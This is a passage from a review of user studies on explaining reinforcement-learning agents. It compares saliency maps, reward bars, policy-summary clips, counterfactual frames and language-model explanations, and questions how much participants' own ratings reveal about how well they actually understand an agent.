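In other studies, people see what an agent does and have to infer the reasons themselves. Anderson and colleagues describe a driving study by Huang and colleagues in which participants decided how much to trust each of two agents. Seeing the states where the choice of action mattered most led them to place more trust in the agent with more training.

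In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed participants clips of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, and with or without saliency maps laid over them. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips helped people understand the agents better than random clips did, but the maps added little. Huber and colleagues suspected this was partly because a heat map is hard to study in a moving picture.

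Clips can also mislead. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small world of four connected rooms. The agent always started in the same room during training and learned to reach the goal from there, but it usually failed when it started in another room. The researchers asked whether clips from the training set-up could prepare people for the agent's behaviour in the unfamiliar room.

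Frost and colleagues compared three ways of choosing ten clips. The first picked ordinary runs at random, and the second picked runs containing the states where the agent was most certain of its action. In the third, a separate program moved the agent to a random reachable spot and then let it continue by itself. They call the runs from this third method counterfactual trajectories because they show what the agent would do if it were somewhere else. These differ from the counterfactual outcomes described earlier, which force a different action in the same state.

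In the first task, participants saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three continuations was the agent's. The other two came from different policies, one of which always reached the goal.

| Clips | Identifying the agent's behaviour | People | Predicting success or failure | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Most certain states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
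| Counterfactual | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

The counterfactual clips did significantly better than the others on the first task. But someone guessing without seeing any clips would have been right 33% of the time, so the best method was about as good as no explanation. People who had watched only ordinary runs were right just 4% of the time, probably because they had seen the agent succeed and expected it to keep succeeding. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

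The second task showed no significant difference between the groups. Each of its two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the questions covered all four. If the questions were spread evenly across the rooms, a participant who always answered "it will fail" would have scored 75%, more than any group's average.

### Policy summaries with reward bars

Septon and colleagues used the same kind of design as Huber and colleagues but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They ran two studies on Mechanical Turk, one with 127 participants and a multi-lane highway driving game, the other with 159 participants and Ms. Pac-Man. Each group watched clips of the agent chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, and half the groups also saw reward bars for those moments. Random clips served as the baseline, so every group had some information about the agent.

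For pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants judged which one each agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Reward bars improved their answers in both games, however the moments were chosen ($p$ between 0.014 and 0.018 on the highway, and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS clips led to better answers than random clips in Ms. Pac-Man ($p = 0.002$) but not on the highway. Septon and colleagues suggest that behaviour on the highway varies too little for the choice of clips to matter much.

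The combination of HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars did not significantly outperform reward bars for randomly chosen moments in either game. Septon and colleagues point to harder questions where the combination seemed to help. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and 55% of people who saw the combination ranked these two rewards correctly, against 44% of those who saw bars for random moments. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (41% to 69% and 34% to 54%). For a Ms. Pac-Man agent that valued blue ghosts slightly more than normal pills, the figures were 31% and 20%, while guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

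The baseline groups did even worse on these questions, scoring 18% on the highway and 12% in Ms. Pac-Man. As in the study by Frost and colleagues, randomly chosen clips seem to have led people to the wrong answer. Ms. Pac-Man eats pills constantly, so an agent that slightly prefers ghosts will still look like one that prefers pills.

### Whether combining methods helps

The table sets out the main results. In the last column, "random clips" means that the baseline group still saw the agent in action.

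| Study | Participants | Game | Explanations compared | What people did | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 | Purpose-built strategy game | Saliency maps, reward bars, both | Described the agent and predicted its targets | Both beat neither on descriptions ($d \approx 0.74$); mixed results on predictions | No explanation |
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | StarCraft II | Causal, detailed causal, relevant variable | Predicted the next action | Causal beat none ($d \approx 0.87$) | No explanation |
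| Huber and colleagues | Lay people | Ms. Pac-Man | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, saliency maps, both | Judged how agents behave | Choice of clips helped; maps added little | Random clips |
| Frost and colleagues | 30 and 57 | Four rooms | Most certain states, counterfactual clips | Identified the agent's behaviour; predicted success | 36% against 4% for random clips; no significant difference on success | Random clips |
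| Septon and colleagues | 127 | Highway | HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars, both | Judged which rewards agents prefer | Bars helped; HIGHLIGHTS did not | Random clips |
| Septon and colleagues | 159 | Ms. Pac-Man | HIGHLIGHTS, reward bars, both | Judged which rewards agents prefer | Bars helped; HIGHLIGHTS helped when there were no bars | Random clips |

The most consistent finding across the studies is that reward bars improved people's understanding, which they did in three different games. Saliency maps consistently did little for lay people, whether shown with reward bars or with clips. Septon and colleagues plausibly suggest that people can see from a map what the agent responds to, but can't easily tell how that information affects its decision.

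The results for policy summaries conflict. HIGHLIGHTS helped in both Ms. Pac-Man studies but not in the highway study, and with clips chosen in a similar way, participants did worse than chance in Frost and colleagues' four-rooms study. The difference may depend on which behaviour the questions covered. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man studies judged the same behaviour that the clips sampled. Frost and colleagues asked about a room that the agent never entered in the clips, and no way of selecting clips from past runs can show what an agent does in a place it has not visited.

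None of the studies in the table shows that a combination of explanations beat each of its parts. Anderson and colleagues did not report this comparison, Septon and colleagues found no significant difference, and Huber and colleagues found little benefit from adding maps to clips. In a later experiment, however, Amitai, Septon and Amir (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, 2024) combined reward decomposition with films of what would have followed from a different action, and reported that the combination significantly improved people's judgements of agents' preferences. These two explanations may complement each other better than most, because the reward bars show the agent's expectations and the films show consequences.

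The combined condition that Septon and colleagues tested also left out part of HIGHLIGHTS. The method normally produces short clips, which in their version show ten states before and after each important moment. Because people need time to read reward bars, the groups with bars saw a single still image for each moment instead. The combined group therefore did not see the pill-eating and ghost-chasing that make the clips informative. The study shows that choosing important moments adds little to reward bars, but not whether watching the agent play would add something.

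### Presentation can look like method

The change from films to stills also affects the comparison between bars and clips, because people who saw reward bars could study a still picture for as long as they liked, while the others watched a film. The format may explain some of the bars' advantage, but the stills also left out useful context, so the bias could go either way. The study by Anderson and colleagues has a similar problem. The group with both explanations could look at four times as many rows of saliency maps as the group with maps alone, so its heavier workload reflects the number of maps as well as the effect of combining the methods.

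In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of presentation by keeping the explanation method fixed. Their system was a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to meet stated goals, rather than an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals that could not all be met. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible plan was worth 27. The system could explain which goals conflicted and which ones a participant would have to give up to add another.

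One group chose questions from a menu and received answers built from fixed templates. The other could type questions freely or click on suggestions, and a language model translated the questions and answers. The same program calculated the conflicts for both groups.

| Interface | People | Average plan value | Reached the maximum | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 65 | 20.5 | 9 | 22.8 |
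| Language model | 66 | 20.8 | 10 | 11.4 |

The difference in plan value was tiny ($d$ about 0.07) and not statistically significant, but people rated the language-model interface as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. If the two groups had also received different explanation methods, and the researchers had measured only the ratings, they would probably have credited the method with an advantage that came from the interface.

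The study does not rule out an effect of presentation on performance, since the averages are compatible with an advantage of up to about 1.8 points for the language model or 1.2 for the templates. The interfaces also differed in more than wording. The language-model version suggested asking whether any other goals would still fit, a popular question that made the system check every remaining goal at once. Language-model users asked half as many questions as template users, but their questions triggered an average of about 42 checks per person.

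Fouilhé and colleagues also found that people who asked the language model more questions made better plans ($r = 0.33$), but found no such relationship in the template group. They take this as a sign that people benefit more from conversational explanations when they engage with them. However, participants chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may have made better plans because they were more motivated or better at planning. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had already found this type of explanation better than none.

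Studies that compare explanations for reinforcement-learning agents should give every method the same interface wherever possible. If one group can question a chatbot about reward bars while another reads a printed decision tree, researchers can't tell whether the bars or the chatbot caused any difference in the results.

### What the questions measure

The choice of questions can favour a method as much as the interface can. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well, because the bars display an agent's preferences and the questions asked about those preferences. One participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills", which is closer to reading a chart than to understanding a game. The problem was worse in Ms. Pac-Man, because participants who saw the bars had some of the information used to determine the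 correct answers. The researchers determined those answers by watching the agents play and looking at their Q-values, parts of which the bars show.

Anderson and colleagues avoided this in their prediction task by showing the explanation afterwards, but their scoring of the descriptions is more open to the same objection. They introduced the reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and gave a quarter of the marks for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score. Participants without bars had to work this out from the agent's behaviour.

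Asking participants to predict the next action has the opposite weakness, because they can answer correctly using a rule of thumb. The participant who expected the tank to attack the weakest enemy was right that time, but the agent generally preferred large, healthy targets.

A test of single moves may also leave out what people most want to know. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues collected 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about a StarCraft II agent. Most referred to a future action that depended on the current one, as when an agent trains marines so that it can attack later. The researchers built a method that adds this later action to a causal explanation, and they report that it led to better outcomes than two other explanation methods in a study with 90 people and three scenarios. The test still included predicting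 the agent's next move, so it could measure understanding of a long-term plan only when that move reflected the plan. Towers and colleagues instead ask people to name the agent's goal.

These studies are also limited by their participants, most of whom were online workers or students playing or watching simple games. Researchers often excluded people with knowledge of AI. Frost and colleagues suggest testing their clips on developers, who would have time to learn the task, the interface and the kinds of behaviour that agents tend to learn. Developers might learn more from a saliency map than a newcomer does in eight minutes, and might be less likely to assume that an agent that succeeds in one room will succeed in the next. They would also have different questions, such as why the agent fails, so studies should test whether they can find faults rather than predict moves.

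### Recent studies without a comparison group

Some recent studies omit the comparisons that made the earlier ones informative. Qian and colleagues, for example, tested one of their decision trees for Ms. Pac-Man on 50 people. Participants used the tree to work out an action for each of four game states, then rated their trust in the tree on a five-point scale. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took.

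Every participant used the same tree, so the study cannot show whether a tree is easier to use than reward bars, a regression formula or no explanation. The study also scored answers against the tree's actions rather than the original agent's, so it measured whether people can follow the tree. Someone could answer all four questions correctly and still mispredict the agent in states where the tree gives a different action.

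The published materials are puzzling even as a test of reading the tree. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree tests feature 13 first, so readers must assume a value for it before they can start. The values also run into the thousands, while the thresholds in the worked example from the same tree are about 20 or less. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust, but to support that, the study would need at least a group without the tree and questions about what the agent itself does.

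*CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with causal graphs, uses ratings to assess explainability. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as that the explanations helped them understand what the agents were doing. Madumal and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019. Their causal explanations significantly improved participants' predictions but did not significantly raise participants' ratings of their own understanding of the agent.

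## Goal identification and the reliability of ratings

Gyevnar and Towers list several objective user measures, including predicting the agent's next action. Some suit debugging an agent, and others suit working in a team with one.

| Use | Measure | What it scores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Next action | Predictions of the agent's next move or moves | Often easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term plans |
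| Debugging | Goal | Choosing the agent's overall goal from a list | Needs several reward functions and an agent trained on each |
| Debugging | Sub-goal | Predictions of what the agent will try to do in the next few moves | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Debugging | Counterfactual | Finding a change to the state that would change the agent's action | Verifying the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
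| Teamwork | Task completion | The score or reward the team achieves | A team can do well without explanations |
| Teamwork | Conflict | How often teammates duplicate work or block each other | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | How long people need to answer or finish | Very noisy, and speed may not reflect a good explanation |

The choice of measure affects which explanation methods researchers can test fairly. A counterfactual state reveals the answer to a counterfactual question, and researchers can't use a goal test to evaluate an explanation that states the agent's goal. Sub-goal questions mostly avoid this problem, but researchers have to label the sub-goals by hand and have no objective way to check the labels.

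### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues chose goal identification because agents learn to maximise their reward over a whole episode, so a question about one move can miss the point of the agent's behaviour. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- **Eat pills:** 1 for each normal pill.
- **Eat power pills and ghosts:** 1 for each power pill and each blue ghost.
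- **Survive:** 0.5 for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They included the last goal because developers also need to notice when an agent is pursuing something that makes no sense to a person.

The researchers recruited 100 people online. In each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. They answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. One method showed a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another gave a chart and a written summary of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. The other two were a SARFA saliency map and a sentence describing the agent's next action.

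Participants identified the goal 53.0% of the time with the videos, 34.9% with the reward forecasts, 28.7% with the descriptions of the next action and 22.5% with SARFA. Guessing would give 25%. With the videos, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine for the forecasts, eight for the descriptions and five for SARFA. If everyone had guessed, about five people would have done so.

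The videos were the only method that let people identify every goal more accurately than by guessing, but accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate power pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the agent that ate normal pills. People who saw the normal-pill agent chose "power pills and ghosts" (46 times) slightly more often than the correct answer (41 times). The mistake is understandable, since an agent chasing power pills also eats normal pills on its way.

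The forecasts mainly helped participants identify one goal. Participants recognised the agent that wanted to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs without understanding the rest of the chart. To tell the other goals apart, they had to connect the size and timing of the rewards with each goal. The charts probably contained enough information to do this, since an agent rewarded for surviving should expect roughly the same reward at every step, while one rewarded for eating ghosts should expect occasional larger ones. A developer who knew the reward functions might have done much better with the same charts.

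When participants saw descriptions of the next action, their accuracy was close to chance except on the survival goal, where it reached 46.5%. Part of that accuracy came from a tendency to answer "survive", which participants did in 144 of their 400 answers. Someone who ignored the descriptions but chose "survive" equally often would have been right 36% of the time on that goal.

With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, "eating pills" received 37 answers, and no other option received more than 25. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network. A saliency map shows what affects the agent's choice, but viewers may assume that the agent is trying to reach the bright regions.

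### Limits of the goal study

The study suggests that explanations covering a longer stretch of play reveal more about an agent's goal than explanations of a single move. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that only watched the agent play. A video of a similar situation also shows the agent playing, so an ordinary clip might have worked just as well, and the study can't show whether searching for a similar situation adds anything.

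The descriptions of the next action provide a partial baseline. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that such a description can sometimes stand in for a no-explanation condition, and the videos outperformed it by about 24 percentage points. But a sentence describing a single move is a much weaker baseline than a clip of play.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) shows how to add the missing baseline. In the study, 20 people read four sample responses and chose which of four objectives best described the trend in them. For half of the 400 judgments, an algorithm selected the samples to explain the objective, and for the other half the researchers drew them at random. Comparing the two halves separates the effect of the selection from the effect of seeing any examples at all.

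The goal study also used only one game and one trained agent per goal. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that the agents sometimes played badly for their own goals, that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction. Mark Towers, the lead author, had helped develop the video and forecast methods, which came first and second. Someone with no stake in the methods should repeat the test, although his involvement does not invalidate the results and the researchers openly reported the forecasts' weaknesses.

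Four questions per method are enough to compare group averages but give little information about any one person. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would have a 31% chance of getting at most one right and the same chance of getting at least three right. Time spent was also a poor predictor of accuracy. People who spent longer overall were more accurate ($r = 0.325$), and a correlation of that size is unlikely to be chance in a sample of 100, but it accounts for only about 11% of the variation in accuracy.

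### Ratings and accuracy in the goal study

After answering the four questions for each method, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how confident they felt, how easily they could identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
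| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The forecasts came second in accuracy but last on all three ratings. Participants rated the descriptions of the next action almost as high as the videos on understanding, although people who saw the descriptions identified the goal little better than chance. Each description was a plain sentence, and participants may have rated how easy it was to understand rather than how much they learned from it about the goal.

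Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Across all four methods, they were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers. About 38% of these were right, compared with about 31% of the rest. For the videos, accuracy rose from 31.2% when participants felt unconfident to 60.3% when they felt very confident, excluding five answers marked "very unconfident". For the descriptions, only 20.8% of the very confident answers were right.

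Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported ratings cannot determine whether an explanation is effective. Their results justify a warning against using ratings alone, but they don't show that ratings are uninformative. The videos were the best method on every measure, and with the forecasts left out, the ratings put the remaining three methods in the right order. The lack of correlation between individuals' ratings and accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a score based on four questions depends so much on luck.

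### Better understanding with lower satisfaction

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence in *GANterfactual-RL* that satisfaction and understanding can diverge. They trained an image generator to alter a Ms. Pac-Man screen so that the agent would choose a different action. The generator treats each action as a style of image, much as similar programs turn horses into zebras in photographs.

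In their user study, participants saw five important moments from each of three agents. The researchers had trained one agent to value blue ghosts, one to value power pills and one to value staying away from ghosts. The baseline group received no explanation and saw only the moments and the agent's actions. The other two groups also saw altered screens, one from the new generator and the other from an older one by Olson and colleagues. Participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and earned one point for each agent they got right.

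The group without altered screens averaged 0.8 points out of 3, the group with the older generator 1.18, and the group with the new one 1.65. The new generator beat both the baseline ($p = 0.001$) and the older generator ($p = 0.038$). But the group without altered screens was the most satisfied, averaging 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.20 for the older generator ($p = 0.004$). The researchers had expected the new generator to raise satisfaction, but their one-sided test gave $p = 0.996$. A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.004, so the new generator probably lowered satisfaction too.

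People without altered screens had less to study and did not know what the screens would have added. Huber and colleagues suggest that interpreting the altered screens took more mental effort, and some participants complained about visual flaws in them. Satisfaction ratings in this study may therefore have reflected how pleasant the task was more than how much people learned.

The improvement in understanding did not help people choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer when playing for them. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. The researchers excluded people who never looked at the altered screens, a rule that could not apply to the baseline group. They kept all 30 people recruited for the baseline group but only 23 of the 30 recruited for the new generator, so those 23 may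 have been more diligent than the baseline group.

In computational tests, the new generator's altered screens made the Ms. Pac-Man agents take the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, and the older generator's did so 20% to 28% of the time. If the screens in the user study were typical, many showed a change that would not have had the stated effect. Imperfect explanations can apparently still help people see which objects matter to an agent's decisions, so a gain in understanding does not prove that each explanation was accurate.

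### Explanations with no content

Another way to test ratings is to give people explanations that contain no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) did this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves, then tried up to five puzzles alone. One group received "placebic" explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." Another received actionable ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." A third received only the recommendations.

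Participants scored higher on a puzzle if they solved it quickly and with few moves. During practice, the placebic group had the highest average score, 0.130, but on the test it had the lowest, 0.102. The actionable group averaged 0.129 on the test, significantly more than the placebic group ($p = 0.024$) but not significantly more than the group without explanations, which averaged 0.110. Ratings of satisfaction and explanatory power did not differ significantly between the groups. The performance results are less certain than the p-value suggests, because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes.

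In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) repeated the comparison with a simpler task and more people. They asked 189 participants to choose the best age for hypothetical people to claim a US Social Security pension. Participants made smaller errors with actionable explanations than with placebic ones ($p = 0.0025$), but found the two equally satisfying. Compared with no explanation, actionable explanations significantly increased the bonuses participants earned for accuracy ($p = 0.036$) but did not significantly reduce their average error ($p = 0.073$).

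The pension study also contains evidence in favour of ratings. People who were more satisfied with the practice session made smaller errors on the test ($r = -0.391$), as did those who rated the explanations as more powerful ($r = -0.321$). Satisfaction with the assistant was not correlated with their errors. However, participants gave their ratings after the test, in which they saw their errors and bonuses after each question, so some may have felt satisfied because they had done well.

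These two studies are only indirect evidence about explanations of agents. The chess study involved sequential decisions, but the researchers wrote the explanations and tested how well people learned chess tactics. The other study's task, choosing a pension age, is a single decision. The studies by Towers et al. and Huber et al. are more relevant because they tested explanation methods on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

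### Formulas that predict ratings poorly

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether people's ratings of explanations agree with computational scores. They used classifiers for mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Unlike reinforcement-learning agents, these classifiers make no sequential decisions. The researchers asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail, then compared the ratings with seven common metrics, including the number of features changed and the distance between the original case and the altered one.

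Across all 85 explanations, only one metric had a significant correlation with the combined rating, and it was modest ($r = 0.307$). That metric, the trust score, measures how much closer the altered case lies to examples of its predicted class than to examples of other classes. Several metrics had stronger correlations within one data set, but the direction varied. The number of features changed, for instance, had a negative correlation with satisfaction for mushrooms, while most correlations for obesity were positive. (The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it. If they did not, a negative correlation means that people preferred more changes, the opposite of their interpretation.)

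The researchers tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the metrics, using several kinds of statistical model, but on average the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean rating. With only 25 to 30 explanations per data set, they could reliably detect only large effects, so the study does not rule out moderate ones.

The problem behind this mismatch could lie in the metrics or in the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues think the metrics fail to capture what people value. But participants in the study did not have to use the explanations for anything, and in the studies with agents, people did not consistently value the explanations that helped them most.

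### Expert ratings in CausalXRL

Some researchers still rely mainly on ratings. In the *CausalXRL* user study, eight experienced players of real-time strategy games rated its causal graphs. Graphs for individual moments averaged 4.63 out of 5 for helping people understand the agent, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for sufficient information. Trust ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.75.

Expert ratings may deserve more weight than ratings from novices. Shymanski and colleagues cite a review in which Lopes and colleagues argue that satisfaction is a better guide when people know the subject and the system. An experienced player is more likely to notice when a graph omits an obvious strategy. But participants did not rate any other explanation method on the same questions, so it is unclear whether 4.63 is high for this group. The experimenter also helped at least one participant who found part of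 a graph confusing, which would not happen for a user working alone.

The study did include a small prediction test, in which players gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graphs and four out of eight without. Each player answered different questions in the two conditions, and could inspect SHAP scores and earlier game states when the graphs were unavailable. If each player answered one question in each condition, as the totals imply, four players did better with the graphs and none did worse, which would happen by chance one time in 16. One sample question asked which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, which is close to asking people to read an arrow in the graph. The researchers reasonably describe the evidence as exploratory.

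### Language models as writers and judges

Language models can turn technical explanations into ordinary sentences. Researchers also use them to rate the results because human ratings take time to collect. A fluent but empty explanation can satisfy people, so it matters whether language models also rate it highly.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models explain the actions of agents in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Each model received the state, the action, a description of the game and feature attributions from Integrated Gradients. Experts scored the explanations from 0 to 2 for fidelity and for soundness, which meant getting the game's physics and the agent's aim right.

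Results depended on the language model and the game. GPT-4o averaged 1.78 for soundness in Cart Pole but 1.05 in Lunar Lander, while o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, scored a perfect 2.00 in both. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 0.48 to 1.90 in Lunar Lander after the researchers trained it on 500 example explanations. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the fidelity score would still not measure whether the attributions were correct. An explanation scored well if it mentioned the features with the highest attributions, which the model had already seen. If Integrated Gradients had picked the wrong features, an explanation that accurately reported them would still have received full marks.

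Belouadah and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to score the Lunar Lander explanations, and took the majority vote. The vote matched the experts' soundness score for 76.3% of the 198 explanations and their fidelity score for 72.2%. The experts gave most explanations the full mark of 2, so a judge that always answered 2 would have matched them almost as often, 74.7% of the time on soundness and 70.7% on fidelity.

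Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure because it corrects for chance agreement, and here it also gives more weight to large disagreements. Kappa was 0.627 for soundness and 0.611 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect agreement, though the paper's abstract gives 0.77. The judges were better at ranking the language models by average score, with rank correlations of 0.824 and 0.765.

The judges did worst on explanations that the experts considered partly right. They identified only 1 of 12 such cases for soundness and 3 of 20 for fidelity. They sometimes gave full marks to a fluent explanation that described one effect correctly but was vague about the others, and sometimes mistook a harmless difference in wording for a contradiction. They also missed about a third of the explanations that the experts considered unsound. When the researchers added more unsound examples by inserting errors into correct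 explanations, the judges caught 80% of them, but these errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

A language model may also base its explanation on memorized knowledge of the game instead of the episode it has been shown. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain why agents had failed in two well-known games. They then disguised one of the games, Lunar Lander, by removing its name and reversing the order of the state's features.

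When the game was disguised, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 wrote explanations that scored higher for conciseness and helpfulness but lower for correctness. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had relied partly on remembered knowledge of the game. However, the game's name indicates that the craft is supposed to land gently. Removing the name takes away this legitimate information, so a drop in correctness does not prove that the models had ignored the episode in their original explanations.

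GPT-5 scored the explanations, including its own, and language models can favour their own writing. One of the researchers read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, but made no formal comparison with several raters. Helpfulness rose while correctness fell, which resembles the results with people and suggests that replacing human ratings with a language model's may reproduce the same weakness at lower cost.

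### The case for keeping ratings

Ratings still measure things that accuracy does not. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting them partly because they indicate whether people are likely to adopt a method, and an explanation cannot help people who refuse to use it. A developer choosing between two equally accurate explanations has good reason to prefer the one that colleagues find easier.

Poor ratings can also help to explain a poor result, because accuracy scores alone do not show whether an explanation was unclear or uninformative. The low ratings for reward forecasts suggest that people struggled with the presentation, so a clearer chart might improve accuracy. The complaints about flawed images in the study by Huber and colleagues also point to a problem the designers could fix.

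To measure overconfidence, researchers have to ask people how confident they are. Someone who misreads a saliency map but feels unsure may look for more evidence before acting, while someone who feels certain may change the wrong part of the agent or trust it when they should not. Confidence ratings for each answer are more useful than a single rating at the end because researchers can check whether people know which of their answers are likely to be wrong.

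The wording and timing of ratings also matter. Qian and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in a decision tree, which is not the same as trust in the agent the tree imitates. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people given inadequate explanations rated their own understanding highly, then lowered their ratings after being tested on it.

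## Tests of whether explanations help find and repair faults

Most of the user studies asked people to predict or describe how an agent plays, not to find out why it plays badly and fix it. To test whether explanations help people find and fix faults, researchers can deliberately give an agent a fault, for example by hiding part of the screen during training. Because they know the fault in advance, they can mark each diagnosis as right or wrong.

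A planted fault makes a good test only if people can't easily find it without an explanation. Researchers also have to mark the answers against the fault itself, which is surprisingly difficult.

### Frogger agents with built-in weaknesses

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps between floating logs on a river to reach lily pads. One agent had well-chosen settings. Another could see cars from further away, which made it so cautious that it spent longer on the road and reached lower levels. The third received a penalty for drowning twice as large as the reward for reaching a lily pad. It learned to avoid the water, never reached a lily pad, and was usually killed by a car.

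The researchers analysed answers from 77 people who watched short clips of all three agents side by side. The researchers chose the clips in 11 ways, using features such as how promising each situation was for the agent or how often it occurred. Participants marked the regions where they thought each agent needed more practice, and the researchers compared these answers with where each agent lost its lives. In the table, 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the greatest possible difference.

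| Clips shown | Well-tuned agent | Far-sighted agent | Water-fearing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most promising moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Least promising moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Most and least promising | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Rarest moments | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Commonest and rarest | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

No selection of moments worked for every agent. People who saw the rarest moments understood the well-tuned agent almost perfectly but badly misunderstood the far-sighted one. A mixture of common and rare moments worked best overall, but showing one clip of each kind worked poorly and left people least confident in their answers.

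Every selection did badly on the water-fearing agent, which had the most serious fault. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that its behaviour was too monotonous for any clip to stand out. The marking may also have contributed, because cars caused most of this agent's deaths, so a participant who correctly wrote that it needed practice on the river would have disagreed with the answer counted as right.

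### A Space Invaders agent that cannot see its ship

Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, looked for a fault that people would not notice just by watching the agent play. They rejected several that were too obvious. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. They settled on an agent that couldn't see its own ship. After long training, it scored almost as well as a normal agent.

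Sixty people without expertise in machine learning watched a video of each of two agents. The researchers told them that one agent had a faulty sensor and asked which agent it was and what it couldn't see. Participants then studied ten counterfactual states for each agent and answered again. Half of them saw altered frames from an image generator, and the other half saw real frames. To find each real frame, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent had acted differently, then chose the one that produced internal network activity most similar to the original frame's.

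| | Generated frames: before | After | Real frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also named the fault | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The generated frames clearly helped. The paper gives two very different p-values for the rise from 57% to 90%, but an exact test on the participants' paired answers would give between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on which participants changed their answers. No group simply watched the videos again, but the group with real frames also had a second attempt and was no better at picking the faulty agent the second time. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from practice alone.

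None of the 60 participants named the fault from the videos, although a random guess would have been right one time in eight. If they had all guessed at random, the chance of everyone being wrong would have been less than 1 in 1,000. They seem instead to have had mistaken theories. One participant thought the faulty agent couldn't see the barriers because the barriers had more damage on the side facing the ship.

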